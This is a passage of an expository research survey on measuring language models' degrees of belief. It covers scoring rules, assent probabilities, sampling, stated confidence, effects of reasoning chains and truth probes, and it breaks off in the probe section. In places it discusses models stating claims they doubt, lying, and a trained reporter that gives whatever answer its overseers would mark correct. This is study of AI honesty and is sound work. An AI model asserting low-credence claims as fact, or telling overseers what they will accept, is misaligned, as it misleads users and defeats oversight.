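# Belief elicitation from language models, and whether models believe what they assert

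## What would it mean for a model to assert what it does not believe?

Belief elicitation means estimating how strongly someone believes a sentence, either by asking them or by watching how they bet. Economists and psychologists have long done this with people, and researchers have more recently tried it on language models. A model can assert a sentence without qualification in one conversation and rate the same sentence as doubtful in the next.

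Suppose a user asks a model when the railway station in a small town opened, and the model answers, "The station opened in 1874." The user then pastes that sentence into a fresh conversation and asks how likely it is to be true. The model answers 30%. If that figure is a fair measure of what the model believes, its first answer was a low-credence assertion, meaning that it stated as true, in its own voice and without hedging, a sentence it believes is probably false.

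A station could have opened in any of dozens of years, so 1874 could still be the best single guess even at 30%. A quiz contestant could reasonably give that answer. But a quiz audience knows that contestants guess, and the user here had no sign that the answer was a guess.

### Credence and bets

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The traditional way to give the number a meaning is through bets. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person with a credence of 0.75 in a sentence should be willing to pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the sentence is true. At a credence of 0.30, the same ticket is worth $30, which a bookmaker would express as odds of 7 to 3 against.

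Credences are also supposed to obey the rules of probability. No credence should be below 0, and credences in a set of alternatives of which exactly one must be true should add up to 1, so a speaker with a credence of 0.30 in the station sentence should have a credence of 0.70 in its denial. The best-known argument for these rules is that breaking them costs money. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a sentence and 0.30 in its denial will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the sentence is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $5 whatever happens. The argument assumes that people bet according to their credences, which they don't always do. A person who hates gambling may turn down a cheap ticket on something she is almost sure of.

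Economists who want to know a person's credence often pay for it. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, describe as by far the most popular scheme of its type, a participant reports a probability r and loses money in proportion to the squared distance between r and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. That squared distance is the Brier score. If her real credence is p, the loss she expects is

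p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

She has no control over the last term. The term (r − p)² is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes her expected loss. Rules with this property are called strictly proper, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) gives the same result for forecasts of whether a patient will fall ill. If her credence is 0.30, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.50 raises it to 0.25, reporting 0.90 to 0.57, and reporting 1 to 0.70. If the loss were the absolute difference between her report and the outcome, rather than its square, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.30 and only 0.30 by reporting 0, so she would do better to exaggerate.

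The Brier score also provides an argument for the rules of probability that doesn't involve a bookmaker. The person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 in the two sentences would have had a slightly better total score with 0.725 and 0.275, whether the first sentence was true or false.

Payment schemes designed to reward honest reports of belief have worked less well in the laboratory than in theory. People who dislike risk have a reason to shift their reports towards 0.5, and few participants can work out why honest reporting is in their interest. Charness and colleagues conclude from their survey that simply asking, with no reward, seems to do as well as the complicated schemes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a leading scheme, the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize so as to cancel out attitudes to risk. They found that telling participants about the incentives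 made their reports less truthful. An online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, summarized in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, likewise suggests that the schemes' theoretical advantages do not always produce better data. The lack of a reward therefore does not make asking a model for a probability an obviously inferior method.

### What a language model computes

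Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce text, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw may give "David", and the second, with "David" now part of the input, may give "Fincher".

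Random sampling can make a doubtful answer sound sure. Suppose a year is a single token, and that after the words "The station opened in" the model gives 1874 a probability of 0.30, 1871 a probability of 0.20, and other years the remainder. It will then write "The station opened in 1874" three times in ten and "The station opened in 1871" two times in ten. Both sentences state the year without qualification, so a reader cannot tell from either one what probability the model gave that year.

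A token probability is an estimate of which word comes next, so the 0.30 is not necessarily the model's credence. In the middle of a fairy tale, for example, a model will give high probability to words that make a false sentence.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives in whatever voice the text suggests. It might produce the station sentence as part of a local history or a hoax, so it is hard to identify any voice as the model's own. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example dialogues and then on preferences. Human or automated raters compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The resulting assistant answers in the first person and in a fairly steady voice, so people can attribute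 assertions to it. But raters see the text of an answer without seeing any credence the model has in it, so they cannot directly reward a match between the two.

### Why nobody can simply pay a model

A scoring rule relies on the respondent wanting the money it pays. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that experiments on people can assume that participants prefer more money, whereas assumptions about what a model wants are hard to justify, and credible incentives are hard to create inside a simulated task. It is also unclear who would be paid. The other party to the deal might be a single chat or the model behind every chat, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the problem. A model would also have grounds to doubt the offer, because people routinely lie to models when testing them, as Forethought's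 *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* acknowledges.

Models have one advantage over people as research subjects. Asking a person what she believes can change what she does next. Researchers can ask a model what it believes in one conversation and ask it to make a decision in another, as Yamin and colleagues do, so that neither answer can influence the other.

For a model, the nearest thing to payment is a training reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give an answer together with a confidence q. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. If an answer has a 0.30 chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 when the model states 0.30, and 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 when it states 1. If only correctness is rewarded, the expected reward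 is 0.30 in both cases. Admitting ignorance earns nothing under that scheme, so it encourages confident guessing.

The model was tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 when the reward included the Brier term. Accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% with ordinary training to 62.1% with the Brier term. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the Brier term, so the improvement only partly carried over.

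This makes the numbers more useful, but it is harder to say whether it makes the model more honest. An experimenter's payment is meant to change what a person reports without changing what she believes. Training, however, alters the model itself, and the reward depends only on the stated number and the right answer, not on any belief. A model could learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong and attach suitable numbers to them, much as a person can imitate a careful forecaster.

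*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. For example, the developers of an AI weather reporter might be able to check its answers on temperature and rainfall but have no record of sunshine. One possible reporter always gives its own best estimate. Another gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. The two behave identically on questions that the developers can check and mark correctly, so feedback on behaviour cannot favour one over the other. They differ on sunshine, where the developers need help. The theorem does not rule out that such training might produce an honest model most of the time.

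### Truth, credence, wording and calibration

Four things are easy to confuse in the station example: truth, credence, expressed confidence and calibration. Whether the sentence is true depends on railway history, not on the model. The model's credence in it is, by assumption, 0.30. The expressed confidence is how sure a reader would take the speaker to be from the wording, which for a bare statement is close to certain. Calibration applies to large sets of sentences, not to a single one. A model is calibrated if about 30% of the sentences to which it gives a credence of 0.30 are true, about 80% of those to which it gives 0.80, and so on.

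Calibration differs from coherence, which is the agreement of credences with one another under the rules of probability, and from faithfulness, which is the agreement between the confidence a model's wording conveys and its measured credence. A model could hold a hundred sentences about stations at a credence of 0.30, with thirty of them true, and state them all flatly. It would be perfectly calibrated but very unfaithful, and a reader who trusted it would be wrong seventy times. Another model could hold a hundred sentences at 0.95 and state them just as flatly when only half are true. It would be fairly faithful but badly calibrated. Either model can be coherent, provided its credences in each sentence and in that sentence's denial add up to 1.

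These distinctions separate several ways of coming to say "The station opened in 1874".

| Case | Is the sentence true? | Credence | What marks the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | 0.95 | The speaker reports a belief, and the belief is wrong |
| Lucky guess | Yes | 0.30 | The sentence is right by chance, and the reader overestimates how sure the speaker is |
| Lie | Usually not | 0.02 | The speaker believes the sentence false and wants the hearer to believe it |
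| Claim made with indifference to truth | Either | Any | The speaker would have said it whatever the credence |

An honest mistake, a lie, a lucky guess, and an assertion made with indifference to the truth can all be worded identically. Checking the facts catches honest mistakes and most lies, but it misses lucky guesses and doesn't distinguish mistakes from lies. Making that distinction requires knowing the speaker's credence in the claim. Indifference is even harder to detect because no single credence reveals it. Detecting it requires testing whether the speaker's assertions change when its credences do.

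### Testimony and lying

People usually treat a flat statement as testimony and believe it on the speaker's word. G. E. Moore observed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is absurd because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it or having grounds for it. Someone reading the same words aloud from a worksheet implies neither. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker needs knowledge, belief or good evidence to assert something, but on any of these views, answering "1874" without qualification at a credence of 0.30 looks doubtful.

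The usual definitions of lying start from belief as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. It does not matter whether the statement is actually false. A politician who sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false. The comrade happens to be there, but on this definition the prisoner has still lied.

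Someone with a credence of 0.30 in a sentence thinks it probably false but does not straightforwardly believe it to be false, so it is unclear whether the traditional definition of lying applies. On belief, Thomas Carson's definition requires only that the speaker either thinks the statement probably false or does not believe it. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who assert something without qualification while agnostic about it are lying. By either standard, the station answer meets the condition on belief. Whether it meets the other conditions for lying depends on whether a model can intend anything, and on whether it has beliefs in the first place. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but judge the evidence inconclusive.

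Measuring a model's credence has a practical use, whether or not one cares about calling the model a liar, because the same behavior can have causes that need different remedies. Yamin and colleagues describe a medical assistant that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be unsure but act as though more questions would burden the patient too much. More accurate beliefs would help with the overconfidence but do little about the reluctance to ask. A developer who sees only the missing questions cannot tell which problem to fix.

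## How can a degree of belief be read from a model's answers?

A language model gives each word in a sentence a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole sentence. This number mostly reflects how long the sentence is and how predictable its wording is, so it isn't the model's credence in the sentence. Keeling and Street give the example of a sequence of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8. Although each word is likely, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014.

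A rare name or odd phrasing lowers a sentence's probability further. "The station opened in 1874" and "1874 was the year that saw the station's inauguration" state the same fact, but few people write the longer version, so a model will give it a far lower probability. Comparing a sentence with its denial doesn't solve the problem, because the denial usually has an extra word.

A simple way to remove the length penalty is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as Kim and Kang (2026) do in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. The mean is 0.8 for the 50-word sequence and would also be 0.8 for a sequence of five such words. Wording still affects the result, because a model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, while a researcher wants probabilities for states of the world. Many strings can describe the same state, and each gets only part of that state's total probability.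 *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sets out this problem formally.

Turning the sentence into a yes-or-no question avoids much of this, because the likely replies are the same few short words however long or odd the sentence is.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

The most careful version of this idea comes from Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, who call it the Minimal Assent Connection. They build up to a definition of credence by way of two that fail. The simplest is the probability of "Yes" as the next token after a question about the sentence p:

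(1) cr(p) = P("Yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

Suppose a model reads "Is it the case that the station opened in 1874?" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.42, "No" 0.18, and everything else 0.40 between them. By definition (1), its credence is 0.42. That is too low, because the model can also agree by replying "Yeah", "Indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". A researcher could instruct it to reply only "yes" or "no", but Hofweber and colleagues want a definition that applies to any model as it stands, and an added instruction changes the text that the model is continuing. They prefer to add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which they call assent sequences:

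(2) as(p) = the sum of P(s | "Is it the case that p?") over every assent sequence s

If other ways of agreeing account for 0.07 of the remaining 0.40, the total probability of assent is 0.49. This is still too low as a measure of belief, because a model can respond without taking a side, for example by replying that, as an AI, it can't discuss such matters. A model that was certain of p but avoided the question nine times in ten would have an assent probability of at most 0.10.

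The remedy is to ignore the dodges. Let ds(p) be the total probability of all the ways of disagreeing, such as "No" and "Never". The final definition is the share of assent within assent and dissent together:

(3) cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If other ways of disagreeing add 0.03 to the 0.18 for "No", then ds(p) is 0.21 and the credence is 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70. Nobody has a complete list of assent and dissent sequences, so researchers can use only "Yes" and "No". This Yes-No approximation gives 0.42 / 0.60, which is also 0.70. The two results match only because of the numbers chosen here. If all 0.10 of the extra probability had gone to ways of agreeing, the full definition would have given 0.52 / 0.70, or 0.74.

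Hofweber and colleagues leave hedged replies such as "I am quite sure that p" off both lists, even though a person who says this is plainly agreeing. They want to ask whether a model's expressions of certainty fit its credence, which they couldn't do if those expressions had helped determine the credence. They also don't require assent to p to match dissent from its denial. A model that agrees with both p and its denial still has credences by this definition, but they are not rational.

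The definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it would give the wrong answer for a model that had learned to lie when questioned. Because it is a ratio, it also discards the total probability of the two answers. Probabilities of 0.0042 for "Yes" and 0.0018 for "No" still give 0.70, even though the model would almost never produce either word.

### Objections to reading credence from "yes"

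Keeling and Street reached a similar formula in the same year and rejected it. They look for a "bridge principle", a rule for deriving credences in propositions from the probabilities of words. Under their Simple Bridge Principle, which restates definition (1), a model's credence in a proposition is the probability it gives to "Yes" when prompted to affirm or deny the proposition. They object, as Hofweber and colleagues do, that "sure" and "absolutely" also express agreement. They add that summing the probabilities of all such words still leaves some probability on tokens that aren't answers, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke". Dividing the total for agreement by the combined total for agreement and disagreement removes the irrelevant tokens and produces the same ratio as definition (3).

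Keeling and Street reject the ratio because of words like "unlikely", "probably" and "unsure". Unlike an irrelevant word such as "triangle", each of these expresses an attitude to the proposition. If the probability of "yes" counts as evidence because of what "yes" means, then the probability of "probably" should count too. But "probably" itself expresses a degree of confidence. A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "Probably" a probability of 0.12, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of each word with the confidence it expresses into one number.

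Hofweber and colleagues have a good reason to exclude hedges, but doing so can distort the measured credence. If a model gives "Unlikely" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.04, Definition (3) sets its credence at 0.60, although nine replies in ten would express doubt. The measure works best for models that usually give a plain yes or no.

The wording of the question is a harder problem. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, yet a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. Choosing one wording as the standard would be arbitrary, and listing synonyms for "yes" doesn't help. We could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to think that the average tracks a credence. They raise these difficulties as part of a wider argument about whether models have credences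 to measure. Even if models do have credences, experiments are needed to find out how much the wording matters in practice.

### Asking the model to mark its own answer

In P(True), a closely related method that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model judges an answer it has just given. A typical prompt is "Question: When did the station open? Proposed answer: 1874. Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false?" *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens and converts the one for "A" into a probability. This requires a model whose provider reveals token probabilities. If they are hidden, a researcher can ask the question repeatedly and count how often the reply is "True", a variant that appears in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026). That paper also includes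 variants in which the prompt lists several candidate answers.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) uses a version that prompts the model with "Is the above answer correct?" and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This applies the Yes-No approximation to the model's own answer, so it has the same weaknesses. It also assumes that including an answer in the prompt doesn't make the model more likely to accept it.

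### Asking many times and grouping the answers by meaning

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by sampling, without access to its probabilities. They can ask "When did the station open?" a hundred times in separate conversations and count the answers. The model seems sure if 95 replies agree, and its confidence seems to be around 40% if the most common answer appears 40 times.

Replies to an open question rarely match word for word, so someone has to decide which of them agree. "1874", "In 1874" and "It opened in 1874" are three strings but one answer. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, describe the usual solution, which is to put two replies in the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a separate language model. The spread of replies over the groups gives a measure known as semantic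 entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of replies in group k. If three out of ten replies give 1874, two give 1871 and the other five each give a different year, H is about 1.83. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the question as a whole. The measure of its credence in a single answer is that answer's share, which is 0.30 for 1874.

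Sampling works only if answers turn up in proportion to how strongly the model believes them. Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that guarantees this, and the person running the model can change the proportions. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives 1874 a probability of 0.30, 1871 a probability of 0.20, and 50 other years 0.01 each, it will answer 1874 about 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, 67% at 0.5, and 9% at 2. Another common setting, top-p sampling, discards all but the most probable tokens, and a strict enough cut-off would leave only 1874. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and no cut-off, because those settings leave the probabilities as they were after training.

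Repeated questions can also miss alternatives that the model has some view about. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B named only two different destinations across 300 separate requests for a single travel destination. When asked once for a whole distribution, it listed 35. A request for one destination calls for a best pick, so a popular choice can be the answer nearly every time even if many others are also likely.

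### Asking for a number

The easiest method is to ask the model for a probability in words or figures, known as verbalized confidence. This needs only the text of the reply, so it works on any chatbot. Kim and Kang ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", using a prompt from a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* instead shows the model its own earlier answer and asks for a score from 0 to 100.

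The method assumes that the stated number depends on whatever state makes the model more or less sure. Chance comes into it as well, since the model draws the digits at random like any other tokens, and might reply 80% in one conversation and 30% in the next. Where token probabilities are available, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a way to average over the draws. The researchers let the model write "0." and read off the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d. They then compute

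c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

where the added 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. If "8" has a probability of 0.5, "9" has 0.3 and "3" has 0.2, then c is 0.78.

Averaging doesn't help if a model gives nearly the same number every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that are simply asked for a percentage report near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of cases, whether they are right or wrong.

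### Asking for a bet

A researcher can also have the model bet invented money, which, like asking it to state its confidence, requires only text. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports a small pilot in which six language models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, and three other models predicted whether each answer was correct. In the betting runs, each predictor started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and had to bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on every prediction, at even odds.

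| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. The stakes clearly carry more information than a bare yes or no, but they are not probabilities. At even odds, a coin staked on a prediction with probability p gains 2p − 1 coins on average, so a predictor that cared only about its expected winnings would stake the maximum on anything above 0.5. The stakes varied partly because each round had 150 predictions and the total staked could not exceed the bankroll, which limited the average stake in the first round to at most 6,667 coins. The smallest stakes marked the predictions least worth betting on, but even those were right three times in four.

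Two features of the pilot probably make the top figure look better than it is. First, the predictors earned coins as they went, and their average bankroll reached 4.3 million by the start of the last round. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same period, so large bets may have been more accurate partly because they tended to come late. Second, the predictors were judging other models, several of which were right at least 90% of the time. A predictor needs little insight into the question to bet heavily on a strong model. To measure a model's credence in its own answer, a researcher would have to ask something like, "How many coins will you bet, at even odds, that the station opened in 1874?" Researchers can also use bets to check whether a model acts on a credence measured some other way.

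### One sentence, several credences

The next table applies all of these methods to the sentence "The station opened in 1874". The results are invented.

| Method | What the researcher does | Invented result | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | Multiplies the word probabilities | 0.10 for "The station opened in", 0.30 for "1874" | 0.03 |
| Minimal assent | Asks, "Is it the case that the station opened in 1874?" | "Yes" 0.42, "No" 0.18 | 0.70 |
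| P(True) | Shows the model its answer and asks if it is true | "True" 0.55, "False" 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Sampling | Asks for the opening date 100 times | 30 replies mean 1874 | 0.30 |
| Verbalized, with the answer | Asks for a best guess and its probability | 1874, with a probability of 90% | 0.90 |
| Verbalized, in a fresh conversation | Asks how likely the sentence is to be true | 30% | 0.30 |
| Bet | Offers even odds on either side | 500 coins on "true" | Above 0.50, with no exact figure |

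The flat statement "The station opened in 1874" is a low-credence assertion if credence is measured by sampling, but not if it is measured by minimal assent. One of the two verbalized figures is above one half and the other is below it. Whether the model counts as having asserted something it doubts can therefore depend on the method used.

The disagreement arises partly because the questions differ. When the researcher asks for a date, the model can answer with any year. A yes-or-no question mentions only 1874, and a model that finds that year plausible may lean towards "Yes". If the model also gave 1871 a credence of 0.70, the two credences would add up to 1.40, but they should total at most 1 because the station opened only once. Sampling, however, understates confidence when a question has several correct answers, because the replies are split among them.

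### Which methods agree, and which are accurate?

Recent experiments on real models find disagreements about as large as the invented ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics problems. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0, so answering raised the expected score only when the model's credence in its answer was above two thirds.

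If the three formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions in much the same order. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The number and the labels correlated at 0.13, the labels and the choice at 0.25, and the number and the choice at −0.07. The stated number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet the models passed on 27% of those questions, which makes no sense if they were at least 90% sure.

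Ghosh and colleagues also show why a well-calibrated measure can be of little use. Averaged over many questions, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is the extent to which a measure separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers. On the 842 questions for which the researchers had every measure, 28% of the answers were correct. A forecaster who assigned 0.28 to every answer would have no calibration error and no resolution, and would score 0.202, where lower is better. After the researchers rescaled each measure to fit a separate set of answers, the verbal labels scored 0.171 and agreement among ten sampled answers scored 0.147. The labels had the smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.037 against 0.070, but only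 half the resolution, because their values stayed close to the average and rarely distinguished the answers that deserved trust.

Results are mixed on whether a model's stated confidence numbers are better calibrated than its token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes 2023 work in which stated numbers could be better calibrated for models trained on human feedback, possibly because that training had spoiled the calibration of the token probabilities. In preliminary tests for *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), probabilities read from the answer options were consistently better calibrated than stated numbers. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compares four ways of judging the parts of compound answers and finds that paired multiple-choice questions did better overall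 than separate true-or-false questions, sampling and verbalized confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds hedging words as a measure and cites earlier evidence that they are often better calibrated than other methods that use the text of a single reply.

Kim and Kang's experiment explains some of the conflict. Using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. After a bare question, the average token score was 0.149, and the models looked underconfident in most of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average was 0.732, and the models looked overconfident in all 20. The difference is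 probably because a bare question leaves the form of the reply open, so the exact string "1874" shares probability with "It opened in 1874" and many other replies.

The change affected the order of the scores as well as their size. Kim and Kang measure this with AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The token scores had an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, while the stated numbers stayed at 0.702. Researchers would therefore conclude that asking for a number is better if they used the bare question, but worse if they used the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the method with the higher AUROC changed, by more than chance could explain. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, which supports Keeling and Street's objection about wording.

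Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On average, the models gave correct answers a probability only 0.056 higher than another model's plausible wrong answers, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same probability. Respelling a correct answer to match the dataset's reference answer raised its probability by 0.114, about twice that gap. On questions they had answered wrongly, the models gave their own wrong answer a probability 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer, without being told whose it was. This is a reason for caution about P(True), which also asks a model to judge its own answer.

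These results favour sampling when a researcher has enough compute, since it took about ten times as much as a single answer in Ghosh and colleagues' tests. The results come mainly from small models with public weights, and the stated confidence of much larger models may be more informative. Manchingal and colleagues report a range because the right number is uncertain. They fine-tune several versions of a model on the same data and take the lowest and highest probability that any version gives each answer. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every rival. Otherwise it lists the answers that could still be the most probable. For 1874, a range of 0.20 to 0.45 would convey the uncertainty better than 0.30 alone. But the range covers only differences between versions of the model, not between methods of asking.

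### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which undermines any method that relies on the probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose a model reasons about the station and writes, "The line reached the town in 1873, so the station must have opened the following year." By the time it gets to its final answer, 1874 is almost the only possible continuation and may have a probability of 0.99. That figure shows how well the answer fits the reasoning, which the model might easily have written differently. In symbols, with q for the question, r for a chain of reasoning and a for the answer:

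P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The token probability of an answer at the end of one reasoning chain is the probability of that answer given both the question and that chain. If 30% of the model's chains end in 1874, each with near certainty, then the probability of 1874 given the question alone, P(a | q), is about 0.30. Estimating this figure takes a sample of many complete chains, because a single chain doesn't show how often the others end in 1874.

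Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in multiple-choice tests in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned first, its accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77, so the remaining errors were harder to spot. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of a model that answers questions about images. In the version that answered at once, the spread of probability over possible answers exposed errors with an AUROC of 0.899. In the version that reasoned first, the AUROC was 0.492, no better than guessing.

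Welch and colleagues tested the explanation directly, also on models that work with images. They took chains of reasoning that already contained the final answer, blanked out every mention of it, and measured the answer's probability again. Their score is 0 when confidence ranks answers randomly and 1 when it ranks them perfectly. Token probabilities scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised the score to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Early mentions of the answer therefore account for most of the drop on that set of questions. On a set of mathematical problems, blanking out random tokens itself lowered the score, which makes that result harder to interpret.

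Reasoning mostly didn't lower the score for agreement among ten samples. On the mathematical problems, that score rose from 0.345 to 0.684, while the score for token probabilities fell from 0.432 to 0.219. The agreement score did fall on a task of naming pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy either. Having the model check its own answer gave mixed results. On the mathematical problems, prompting the model to reason raised the score from 0.473 to 0.557, but a version of the model trained to reason scored only 0.291.

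Signs of doubt can also be found in the reasoning itself. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a confidence score that uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning, leaving out the final answer. *When Thinking Hurts* also recovers a usable warning of errors from the reasoning. Such a score can flag a chain of reasoning as doubtful overall, but it doesn't give a credence for any particular sentence in it.

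## Can a degree of belief be read from a model's internal activations?

When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its internal computations as well as its answers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. If the model computes whether a sentence is true while processing it, these vectors should contain some trace of the result. A truth probe is a small classifier used to detect that trace.

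To build one, a researcher starts with a list of sentences labelled true or false, runs each through the model, picks a layer, and copies out the vector h for the sentence's last token. The last token is the usual choice because information in these models only flows forwards. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of "The earth is round", where the vector for "The" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, while the vector for "round" can draw on all of it. The simplest kind of probe then computes

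score = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b to bring the scores as close as possible to 1 for sentences labelled true and 0 for sentences labelled false. The language model itself does not change. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but suppose the vector for "The station opened in 1874" had only two, 2 and −1, and training had produced weights of 1.2 and 0.5 and a constant of −1.05. The weighted sum plus the constant would be 0.85, giving a score of 0.70.

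A probe's score of 0.70 is the model's credence only if the probe responds to truth, rather than to something that correlates with truth in the labelled list. The score must also measure the model's confidence rather than the probe's.

### Probes trained on labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell made the method well known in 2023 with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained small neural networks on activations from five layers of two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and tested each network on a topic left out of its training. A probe that can tell true sentences about inventions from false ones after training only on other topics, such as animals and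 cities, has presumably found something more general than facts about one topic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the accuracy as 71%, compared with 53% for asking the model directly after showing it five examples. Researchers still use the method, for example in *LUMOS* (2026), which applies it to score the options in multiple-choice questions.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and at first got similar results, with accuracy ranging from 69% to 97% on topics left out of training. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

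| Test sentences | Training sentences | Accuracy across three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics, no negations | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, no negations | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated sentences about companies | 53–60% |
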